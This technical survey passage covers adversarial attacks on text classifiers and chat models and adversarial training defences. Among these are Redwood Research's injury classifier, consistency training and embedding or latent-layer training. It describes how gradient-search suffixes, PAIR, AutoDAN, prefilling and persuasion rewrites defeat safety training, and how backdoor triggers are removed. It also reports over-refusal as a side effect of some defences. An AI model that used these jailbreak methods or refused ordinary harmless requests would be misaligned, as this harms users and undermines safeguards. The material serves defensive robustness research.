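Researchers still use HotFlip's formula, and not only on the classifiers it was built for. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose edits that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy. In *One Word is Enough* (2026), a gradient-guided change to a single word succeeded in up to 91% of attacks on models that rank documents.

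### Checking the estimate before using it

The greedy coordinate gradient method uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model to find which swap works best. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it as an attack on the safety training of chat models. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) traces the method back to HotFlip through AutoPrompt, which optimises a few tokens added to a prompt.

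Howe and colleagues adapted the attack to classifiers. Their version appends ten arbitrary tokens to the text and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient and shortlist, for each of the ten positions, the 256 tokens with the best estimated effect.
2. Pick 128 single-token swaps from the shortlists and run the model on each resulting text.
3. Keep the swap that brings the model closest to the wrong label, and start again from there.

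The shortlists contain 2,560 swaps, so each round tests 5% of them. A round takes one backward pass and about 129 forward passes, so 128 rounds take about 16,500 forward passes for a single input. The checks take up most of the computation, but they are necessary because the gradient is, according to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap.

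This search always adds ten tokens, even if three would be enough, so it doesn't look for the smallest change. It also doesn't change the original words, so it cannot find a failure caused by replacing one with a synonym. And because it changes one token per round, it may miss a pair of tokens that flip the output only when used together.

The method is still in use. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the calculated gradient with a predicted one and leaves the other steps unchanged. This works because the prediction only has to put enough useful swaps on the shortlist. *ADAPT* (2026) draws on the method to study the features inside a language model.

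### Sampling at random

Random sampling needs only the model's final answer. If a share p of the allowed changes cause a flip, finding one takes 1/p calls on average. Two of the 11 altered versions of the toy review cause a flip, so the average is 5.5 calls. If one version in a million caused a flip, the average would be a million calls.

Random sampling also tends to return large changes. In a 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word, a randomly drawn version differs from the original in about 18 words, because each position has a one-in-nine chance of keeping its original word. Howe and colleagues give their random-token attack many more rounds than their gradient-guided one, because each random-token round takes much less compute.

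Random edits become much more effective when the attacker can see the model's scores and keep the best results. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models, which score chatbot replies so that developers can use the scores in training. An attack succeeded if its edits made a rejected reply score higher than the preferred one. Simple random edits to characters and words succeeded on 93.3% of the rejected replies, and HotFlip on 95.3%. Each attack could test 256 texts per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 texts. The random edits averaged 98 steps, counting each failure as 512, so these were not small changes.

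### What a more expensive search finds

New attacks often also change which edits are allowed, which makes it hard to tell whether the search itself has improved. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared search methods on the same allowed sets. The table gives their results for BERT on 1,000 reviews from Yelp, a site where customers review businesses. The success rate is the share of all attacks that succeeded, and the number of calls is averaged over successful attacks. One allowed set takes its substitutes from WordNet, and the other from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units.

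| Search method | HowNet: success | Calls | WordNet: success | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 72.3% | 279 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, all words tried at each step | 93.2% | 3,668 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 95.6% | 19,810 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

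Particle swarm search keeps 60 altered copies of a text and repeatedly combines them with the best versions found so far. With HowNet substitutes, it gained less than five points over the ranked search but used about 170 times as many calls. With WordNet substitutes, the gain was much larger. At least 20% of those reviews had an adversarial example that the ranked search missed.

The choice of substitutes mattered more than the choice of search. Switching from HowNet to WordNet and changing the similarity check reduced the ranked search's success rate by almost 38 percentage points. Ranking by gradients had no general advantage, since deleting or blanking out words worked at least as well in 12 of 15 comparisons.

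For long texts, Yoo and colleagues recommend the ranked search, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of words, while that of beam search grows with the square of that number. The ranked search is a sensible choice for generating training data in bulk, but the data will lack the flips it misses.

### Putting the original words back

Once an attack has found a flip, a second search can make the change smaller. It restores the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration if the label is still wrong. The three-edit version of the toy review scores −0.2. Restoring "superb" gives 0.7 and restoring "slow" gives 0.2, so both edits are necessary. Restoring "film" gives −0.1, which is still a flip. Two edits remain, which is the fewest possible because no single swap flips this review.

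Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) built their attack, TAMPERS, around this step in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*. Like BERT-Attack, it needs the model's label probabilities but not its parameters. It ranks words by the largest drop in the correct label's probability that replacing each one can cause, then swaps them in that order until the label flips. Next, it restores the lowest-ranked of the swapped words. To keep the label wrong, a genetic algorithm, which mixes and randomly alters a small population of texts, searches for new substitutes for the other swapped words. TAMPERS repeats this with the next-lowest word until the search fails, then returns the last version that worked.

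The ranking rule affects the number of edits on the toy review. The best substitutes lower the total by 0.9 for "superb", 0.4 for "slow" and 0.1 for "film", so TAMPERS would swap "superb" and "slow" and stop at two edits. BERT-Attack's ranking puts "slow" last. If TAMPERS used that ranking, it would first try to restore "slow", which would undo the flip, so it would stop with three edits without trying to restore "film".

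On film reviews averaging 225 words, TAMPERS changed 2.3% of the words, or about five per review, while BERT-Attack changed 6.6%, or about fifteen. Both succeeded on more than 96% of the reviews. TAMPERS took 98 seconds per review, compared with 1,495 for a particle swarm attack and 2,477 for an earlier genetic attack. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that TAMPERS still needs many calls, because the genetic algorithm starts from scratch after every restoration.

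Restoring words is especially useful to an attacker who sees only the label and has no scores for ranking words. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*, replace many words at random to flip the label and then shrink the change, learning which words matter from the swaps that altered the label. *HQA-Attack* (2024) also starts with random replacements and then restores original words. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) applies the approach to adversarial training by training a detector of machine-generated text against an attack that keeps only some of its first edits.

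### Why the result may not be the true minimum

A search can restore original words until undoing any one of the remaining edits would lose the flip, but a smaller set of edits to different words may still flip the output. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 1.2, the label flips below zero, and an attack can swap five words, A to E. Swapping A lowers the score by 0.5, and swapping D or E lowers it by 0.4 each. Swapping B or C alone lowers it by only 0.1, but swapping both lowers it by 1.3, because the classifier treats that pair as a phrase. A greedy search picks A, D and E and reaches −0.1. Restoring any one of them makes the score positive again, so the search stops at three edits. Swapping only B and C would also have given −0.1.

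This can't happen with the toy classifier if the search ranks words by their best substitutes, because each swap has the same effect whatever the other words are. In some models, an edit has less effect the more edits have already been made. Lei, Wu and colleagues proved this for some neural text classifiers, under a simplifying assumption, in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018). When this holds, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest effect possible with the same number of edits. That may still be too little to flip the output. The best two edits to the toy review lower its score by 1.3, and 63% of that is 0.82, which would leave the review positive.

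The assumption of diminishing returns can also fail on real models. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) gives an example from BERT in which one swap added 0.0024 to the attack's objective after a few edits, but 0.0281 after those same edits plus some others. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even so, Yoo and colleagues suspect that diminishing returns hold approximately for models like BERT, and the small gap between greedy and beam search in their HowNet results fits this.

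The gap between attacks can be much larger on a model that has had adversarial training. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, tested such a model on detecting propaganda. BERT-Attack changed the model's label in 32% of cases, and their own beam search changed it in 97%. Part of the difference may be due to the beam search having looser rules, since it could also delete words and its altered texts were less similar to the originals.

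When the minimum is small, a tester can confirm it by brute force. A 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word has 160 single swaps, 12,160 double swaps and 583,680 triple swaps. After 160 calls to the model, the tester knows whether any single swap flips the output. With more swaps, there are soon too many combinations to check one by one, so some researchers try to prove a result for all substitutions at once.

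### Small changes as training data

A small change that flips the output shows where the model's decision boundary lies, the point at which its output switches. Swapping only "superb" in the toy review gives 0.3, and swapping "slow" as well gives −0.1. The boundary therefore lies between two texts that differ by one word, and training on the second with the label "positive" corrects the model where it is only just wrong. A flip after many edits locates the boundary less precisely. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that changing enough words can move an example across the boundary.

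Smaller changes are also more likely to leave the correct label unchanged. Suppose each swap has a 5% chance of changing the right answer, independently of the others. The original label would still be right 77% of the time after five swaps, about as many as TAMPERS made per film review, but only 46% of the time after fifteen, roughly as many as BERT-Attack made. Yoo and colleagues found that texts with fewer changed words generally scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to the original.

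But a one-word change can alter the meaning. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, TAMPERS flips the output for a positive review by changing "a good film" to "a harmless film", which removes most of the praise. Fazla and colleagues' attack also aimed for few changes, and about a third of its successful examples altered just one word. Human judges checked a sample of its altered fact-checking texts and found that only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense.

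A search for minimal changes also finds only failures close to its starting texts. Searching around the toy review can show how the classifier handles "superb" and "slow", but not whether it misreads sarcasm or a review written as an anecdote. The available substitutes limit the search further. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, criticises TextFooler and BERT-Attack for taking candidates from outside sources without adapting them to the target model's weaknesses. A developer who runs either attack on the same thousand reviews every round will keep collecting near copies of those reviews, and any blind spot far from all of them will remain.

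## Retraining on the failures, round by round

With D for the clean training data and P for the pool of failures found so far, the loop of attack and retraining runs as follows:

1. Train a first model on D and start with an empty pool P.
2. Draw a sample of inputs that the current model gets right, and attack each one with the current model as the target.
3. Check whether the original label still fits each altered input that changed the output. Relabel or discard the ones where it doesn't.
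4. Add the confirmed failures to P.
5. Train on a mix of D and P, and save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters at that point.
6. Measure clean performance and attack the new checkpoint on fresh inputs. Then stop, or go back to step 2.

For step 5, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, write the standard objective as the sum of two averages:

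$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim P}\big[L(f_\theta(x'),y)\big]$$

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and each altered input x′ keeps the label y of its original. Read literally, this formula gives the pool of failures as much total weight as the clean data, whatever the pool's size. With 10,000 clean examples and 500 failures, each failure would count 20 times as much as a clean example. If a developer merges the two sets instead, every example has the same weight, and the failures make up less than 5% of the total. Chen and Ji repeat the attack and the training three to five times, until the results settle.

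### Two rounds with invented numbers

Suppose a developer trains a sentiment classifier and draws 1,000 fresh reviews in each round. All the counts in this example are invented.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the model gets right, and the developer attacks | 900 | 890 |
| Attacks that change the output | 600 | 356 |
| Rejected because the edit changed the right label | 90 | 89 |
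| Confirmed flips, added to the pool | 510 | 267 |
| Pool after the round | 510 | 777 |

Counting only confirmed flips, the attack success rate falls from 57% of the attacked reviews to 30%. Clean accuracy slips from 90% to 89%.

A developer who skips the second attack and tests the retrained model only on the 510 old failures will stop retraining far too early. The model has learned those failures and gets 485 of them right, which makes the attack's success rate look like 5%. The same attack, run again on the retrained model, still finds new failures on three reviews in ten.

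### Where the loop goes wrong

A pool of adversarial examples becomes less useful as retraining changes the model they were meant to fool. The usual remedy is to run each new attack against the latest model. For *Adversarial NLI*, a dataset for judging whether one text follows from another, human annotators tried to fool a different model in each of three rounds. According to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), the later models had trained on data from the earlier rounds. If annotators in the first round mostly exploit a weakness with numbers, the next model should handle numbers better, and they have to look for another weakness. It is also sensible to keep the old examples in the training data, since training only on the newest failures could undo an earlier repair.

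Wrong labels do more damage in the pool than in ordinary data because the search concentrates on inputs where the model's output differs from the label. If an edit turns "a good film" into "a harmless film" and the review is still labeled positive in the pool, training teaches the model to ignore a real difference in meaning. The problem can also grow over the rounds, because a better model has fewer real flips left to find, and a larger share of the remaining output changes are correct responses to bad edits. In the invented example, the rejected share rises from 15% to 25%.

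Too little clean data can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. After Chen and Ji trained a small recurrent network on examples from TextFooler, its accuracy at sorting unaltered questions by type fell from 90.8% to 87.6%. The test has only 500 questions, so the drop is 16 questions. On long film reviews, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.8%. With too much clean data, the failures may barely affect the model, as when a few hundred are mixed with a hundred thousand ordinary examples.

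A model can also fit the pool for the wrong reasons. Attacks leave marks, such as stilted synonyms, and if most examples with those marks share a label, the model can learn the marks instead of the task. Chen and Ji describe a related case in which a model correctly labels a review positive because of the word "clever". After a synonym swap, it still labels the review positive, but mainly because of the neutral word "cinema". It also mislabels a negative review in which "pesky" replaces "dull", again because it relies on "cinema".

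Their remedy adds a penalty when the model gives a word and its substitute different importance. With it, the recurrent network scored 91.0% on the unaltered questions, so the earlier loss of accuracy disappeared. The evidence about the model's reasons is weaker than the accuracy figures, because it depends on a method for attributing a prediction to individual words, and such methods can be unreliable.

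### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the most ambitious early attempt to run this loop on language. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless task to practise for settings where a single mistake would be catastrophic. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that a character was injured in the new sentence, and the system rejected the sentence if the estimate was too high. Injury included illness, death and any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

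The failure that mattered was the classifier accepting a sentence that introduced an injury. Attackers could rewrite anything, including the three opening sentences, as long as the last sentence still introduced an injury. This allowed far more texts than a synonym attack does, and no program could check whether a text met the condition.

The team trained the first classifier, a model with 304 million parameters, on 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled. It then ran three rounds, each with a different attack, and after each round trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

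In the first round, contractors wrote examples by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it described an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second round, OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrased the hand-written examples, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted. For the third round, the team built a rewriting tool. It highlighted the words with the largest gradients, and clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each one lowered the score. The tool worked much like BERT-Attack, but a person chose the edits and could also rewrite freely. Contractors produced another 4,904 training examples with the tool.

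Contractors were supposed to submit only injurious snippets, but labellers marked just 46% of the hand-written training examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones as injurious. Without this check, the classifier would have learned to reject many harmless sentences. Even careful labellers found the adversarial snippets hard to judge. On the test sets, two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of them, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets.

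Ziegler and colleagues measured progress by the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure. With the tool, this time rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). The failures also became milder. The worst of ten examples against the original classifier revealed that a character had only one hand left, while the worst of ten against the final one implied that a character's father was dead.

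Doubling the time needed to find a failure is a real improvement, but 26 minutes is still very little. If each further round of attacks and retraining doubled it again, it would take six or seven more rounds for the time to reach a full working week.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions. Retraining had therefore created few new weaknesses. Most of the weaknesses that remained had existed from the start, and three rounds of searching had missed them.

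On ordinary text, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The test set held 100,033 random snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of those. With so few misses at the start, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Most of this reliability came from a very strict cutoff. The system rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, and so discarded around a quarter of the harmless snippets. Readers comparing filtered and unfiltered stories liked them about equally well.

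### What the team later took back

In a later retrospective, the Redwood team wrote that its first announcement had been too positive. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. The training had neither lowered the failure rate on random text nor removed the blatant failures. After publication, a researcher spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, below the cutoff. A larger model would probably catch that sentence, but this wouldn't show how long an attacker using the same tool would need to fool the larger model.

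The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of rewritten snippets. This shortcut would have worked on the training data, where 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites were injurious but only 10% of the original snippets were. A classifier that became more likely to flag text in that style would have taken the contractors longer to fool without getting any better at recognising injuries.

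Other choices had weakened the training:

- The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, so many of them found a simple trick and kept repeating it.
- The instructions told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which led them to borderline cases. The pool contained few blatant failures for the classifier to learn from.
- The small model learned little from the pool. At a cutoff of 50%, the final classifier called more than 99% of the rewrites in a validation set harmless. Showing adversarial examples to the classifier three to five times as often had almost no effect.

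A better-run project might have done better, so the team did not conclude that adversarial training fails. They recommended retraining after each of many small batches of attacks.

### Twenty rounds of human-written examples

Frequent retraining had already worked fairly well on a smaller problem. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) studied the task of judging whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. It used only ten paragraphs, to make 20 rounds of data collection feasible.

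The researchers compared three ways of collecting the sentences, each with its own group of crowd workers, who wrote 550 sentences per round. The first group saw no model. The second tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout. The third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the sentences written against it so far. Workers earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model, provided other workers confirmed its label. The training data also included sentences that failed to fool the model, as long as their labels were confirmed.

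At least three people labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a sentence if all three agreed or, when they disagreed, if four out of five people did. This check and a filter for spam and badly written sentences removed 30% of the sentences from workers who saw no model and 37% of those written against the retrained model.

For the main test, researchers wrote 979 questions about the same ten paragraphs. The questions were meant to be challenging, but were written without a model to fool. After 20 rounds, a model trained on sentences written to fool the retrained model answered 84.4% correctly. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on sentences written without a model to fool, which implies that the second model answered about 79% correctly. People answered 93.2% correctly.

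However, the ordinary sentences gave the best results for the first four rounds. This may explain why an earlier single-round study by Kaushik and colleagues found gains only on adversarial test questions. A small set of unusual, difficult sentences may be hard to learn from, while a large set covers more of the task.

The gain also held for ALBERT, a newer language model that was not used to collect the sentences. It scored 69.1% before training on any of them.

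| Sentences used for training | Number kept | ALBERT's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 7,684 | 83.1% |
| Written against a fixed model | 7,102 | 84.6% |
| Written against a model retrained each round | 6,911 | 85.8% |

The last row has the highest accuracy despite having the fewest examples. Most of the improvement from 69.1% came from adding new sentences about these paragraphs, adversarial or not, and the attack added another 2.7 points. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value in the long run.

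The adversarial sentences were also more varied and contained fewer accidental clues to the label. A model that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time for sentences written without a model to attack, and 69.7% of the time for those written to fool the retrained model. This kind of attack therefore seems to have reduced this shortcut, though 69.7% is still far above chance.

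The gains therefore extended to ordinary questions, but only those about the ten paragraphs in the training data. On two standard tests with other texts, the models from all three settings did about as well as the starting model, which had seen none of the new sentences. The result differs from Redwood's on ordinary text partly because there was more room to improve here. Redwood's classifier missed two injuries in 2,447 before any adversarial training, while the model trained on ordinary sentences here still got about one question in five wrong.

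### Consistency training

Both projects depended on people to write attacks and check labels. *Consistency training* avoids much of that cost by penalising differences between the model's outputs on a clean input and an altered one. In its general form, which Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) give in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, the penalty is the average of d(f(x), f(x′)), where d is some measure of disagreement. A developer can add it to the ordinary loss with a weight λ:

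$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\big]$$

The second term needs no label. The altered input can come from a search, but a random permitted edit is cheaper.

On its own, the penalty would favour a model that ignores its input, like the spam filter that labels every message spam. Altinisik and colleagues work through a simple case, a linear model that predicts y as θx. Shifting the input by δ changes the prediction by θδ, so with equal weights the combined loss for each example is (θx − y)² + (θδ)². The best value of θ is then

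$$\theta=\theta_0\cdot\frac{S}{S+n\delta^2}$$

Here θ₀ is the value of θ from ordinary training, S is the sum of the squared inputs, and n is the number of examples. With one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5, ordinary training gives θ = 0.5. A shift of δ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. As δ grows, θ approaches zero and the model responds less and less to its input.

For chat models, the training target is usually the model's own answer to the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded that answer and trained the model to repeat it when the prompt also contained a misleading cue, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. For jailbreaks, they kept only pairs where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, so the method still involved a simple search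 for failures. On a set of clearly harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

Part of that gain came from refusing more in general. The trained model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that look harmful. A gentler version, which matched the model's internal activations instead of its words, answered 88.3% of them, but jailbreaks succeeded against it 38.1% of the time on average over two tests, compared with 5.7% for the first version. Irpan and colleagues expected mixing in examples of harmless requests to solve the problem, but did not try it.

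Later work supports Redwood's advice to keep the training data fresh. If the developer records the target answers once and reuses them, the model can memorise their wording. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* instead has the model write a new answer to the altered prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and gives its own probability for each token of that answer. Training reduces the average of

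$$\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(\text{token}\mid\text{altered prompt})}{p_{\text{copy}}(\text{token}\mid\text{clean prompt})}$$

Suppose the user insists that the answer is C. The model gives C a probability of 0.6, and the copy, which doesn't see the user's claim, gives it 0.1. The term is then log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes C less likely. If both gave C a probability of 0.6, the term would be zero.

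Across three model families, the share of questions on which the model adopted the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1% after training on fresh answers, and to 11.2% after training on recorded ones. Training on recorded answers also damaged other abilities, in one case lowering a math score by 28 points. Training on fresh answers largely avoided such losses.

The same experiments used a language model, trained by trial and error, to write jailbreaks. An automatic grader scored how harmful each answer was. Ziegler and colleagues had tried and failed to train an attacker, but they had no program that could tell whether a sentence described an injury.

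A measure of consistency over a whole answer can miss the errors that matter most. For example, after a typo in the prompt, a summary of a medical report may keep nearly all of its wording but change the diagnosis. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, therefore split each output into segments, match the segments from the clean and altered prompts, and penalise those whose meaning changed most. On summarisation tests with typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, this made models more robust than training for consistency over the whole output.

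If a model gets the clean question wrong, all of these versions of consistency training teach it to give the same wrong answer to every rewording. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, so they used only prompts that the model already handled safely. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani which found that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misaligned behaviour. Developers therefore still have to check the clean answers, though they no longer need to label every altered version.

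## Training on perturbed embeddings instead of edited text

Searching over words at every training step is too slow for most developers to do with a large model. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests that carry suffixes from the greedy coordinate gradient attack. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that each suffix took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, and that a single update of Mistral-7B, a small open model, took 26 minutes.

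The paper's own method, *continuous adversarial training*, needs 10 forward and 10 backward passes per example, and an update took 3.2 seconds. Each update covered a quarter as many examples as in the method it was compared with. Accounting for that, the time per example fell by a factor of about 120. The method saves time by attacking the embeddings, which can change by small amounts, and never turning the result back into words.

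### Finding a damaging vector

A prompt x with tokens v₁ to vₙ enters the model as the embeddings E(v₁) to E(vₙ). The attack adds a vector δᵢ to each of them, with a limit ε on its length. It starts from a harmful request and a harmful answer ŷ that the developer has chosen, and repeats this step:

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

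Here α is the step size, and p_θ(ŷ | x+δ) is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer ŷ to the perturbed prompt. Each step moves every number in every embedding by α in whichever direction makes that answer more likely. If a δᵢ becomes longer than ε, the attack shrinks it back to length ε.

Suppose a token has the embedding (0.20, 0.70), the gradient there is (3.1, −0.4) and α is 0.01. The step moves the embedding to (0.21, 0.69), and the next step uses the gradient at that new point. A gradient is reliable over such a short distance, so the attack doesn't need the trial runs that word swaps need. Xhonneux and colleagues took ten steps per example and set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average size of the model's token embeddings.

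The perturbed vectors usually match no words, so nobody could type the prompt or check what it means. This would be a serious problem in classifying film reviews, where a large δ might change the correct label without anyone noticing. It matters less for a harmful request, because refusing is still right if the model is about to give the harmful answer.

### Away from one answer and towards another

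Once the attack has found δ, the model trains on the perturbed prompt. The loss has three parts:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\Big]\;\underbrace{-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_u,y_u)}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]}_{\text{utility}}$$

The away term makes the harmful answer ŷ less likely, and the toward term makes the safe answer y more likely. In these experiments, y was always a one-line refusal. The utility term trains the model on unperturbed ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u) so that it keeps answering normal questions.

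Suppose that, given the perturbed prompt, the model has a 0.10 probability of giving the harmful answer and a 0.20 probability of giving the refusal. The away term is then −2.30 and the toward term is 1.61, so their sum is −0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.80, the sum falls to −4.38. The away term has no lower limit, because making the harmful answer ten times less likely always lowers the term by another 2.30, even when the model would almost never give that answer. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs that nearly switch off a term once it is low enough.

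Later methods often replace the utility term with a penalty for departing from the original model θ₀ on ordinary prompts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_u)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_u)\big)$$

This Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities match for every possible answer, and it grows as they differ more. Without a term of either kind, the model could satisfy the first two terms by refusing every request.

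### Transfer from vectors to text

Real attackers type text, so training on perturbed embeddings is useful only if it also protects the model against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on 40 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, the training reduced the success rate of the greedy coordinate gradient attack from 87.5% to 17.5%. It reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, which generates jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, from 65% to zero. But the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, fell only from 90% to 77.5%.

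The perturbations seem to cause the improvement. When the researchers ran a closely related version of the training on Gemma, a small model from Google, but left out the attack, the model became no more robust. Across versions of Gemma trained with different values of ε, they also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under suffix attacks. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high would give with only four models, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

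Protection learned from embedding attacks can also transfer too weakly to be worth the effort. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. After a Llama 3.1 model was trained on a fixed set of text attacks, 1.8% of attacks on the paper's benchmark succeeded. Six versions of training with embedding attacks, using the same model and data, left between 2.2% and 7.0% succeeding.

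### Perturbing the inner layers

The token embeddings are only the first of many sets of vectors that a language model computes. *Latent adversarial training* adds the perturbation to a later set instead. If f is the part of the model up to the chosen layer and g is the rest, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that a model's inner layers represent text in a more compressed and abstract form, so a failure that would take a very unusual prompt to trigger might need only a small change to the activations there. Developers could then train against failures whose triggering prompts they had not found.

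Their test on text used the injury data from Redwood Research. They trained a classifier on perturbations at its third layer out of 24, then tested it on the contractors' adversarial snippets, which were not in its training data. Inner-layer training improved the area under a curve of robustness against clean performance by only 1.1% more than embedding perturbations did. Inner layers are a plausible place to look for unknown failures, but this experiment provides little evidence that they are much better than the embeddings.

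Those attacks were untargeted, meaning they pushed the model away from the right output in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead pushed it towards a particular harmful answer. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, only at the prompt's token positions. On Llama3-8B, they combined this with embedding perturbations and refusal training that used the away and toward terms. PAIR then succeeded on 3.3% of harmful requests, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone. For prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, the figures were 6.8% and 13.5%. The comparison model was trained with neither kind of perturbation, so these results don't separate the effect of perturbing the inner layers from that of perturbing the embeddings. The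 researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand, for instance by presenting a request as a history student's question.

Sheshadri and colleagues' strongest evidence on hidden failures comes from backdoors. Another team had trained five models to behave harmfully whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword, and Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour without using the keyword. A separate model gave safer responses higher scores. After ordinary preference training, responses to prompts containing one of the keywords scored −12.7. Inner-layer perturbations raised the scores of all five models substantially. However, the researchers knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, because they trained against a set of harmful answers. Casper and colleagues planted triggers that produced nonsense text and trained on ordinary examples, and some settings strengthened the model's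 response to the trigger.

Most of this work concerns harmful answers, but *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) applies the method to label invariance. The perturbation steers the model away from the right answer to a question, and the model is trained to give that answer anyway. This aims to make it robust to rewordings. More recently, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) perturbs four layers to train models not to leak private information.

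### Starting from a rewritten prompt

An embedding attack stays close to the prompt it starts from. A persuasive rewrite of a request can have different words, a different length and a different structure, so it may lie far outside the region that the training covers. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues dealt with this in *MixAT* (2025) by rewriting the prompt first and perturbing the embeddings of the rewrite. If R(x) is the set of rewrites, the search covers

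$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The rewrites use 40 persuasion strategies. By default, half of the training batches start from a rewrite and half from the plain request. The table shows results for Llama3-8B. The attack columns give the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. The "any attack" column counts a request if at least one of seven methods succeeded, including simply asking. The last column gives the percentage of requests the model answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

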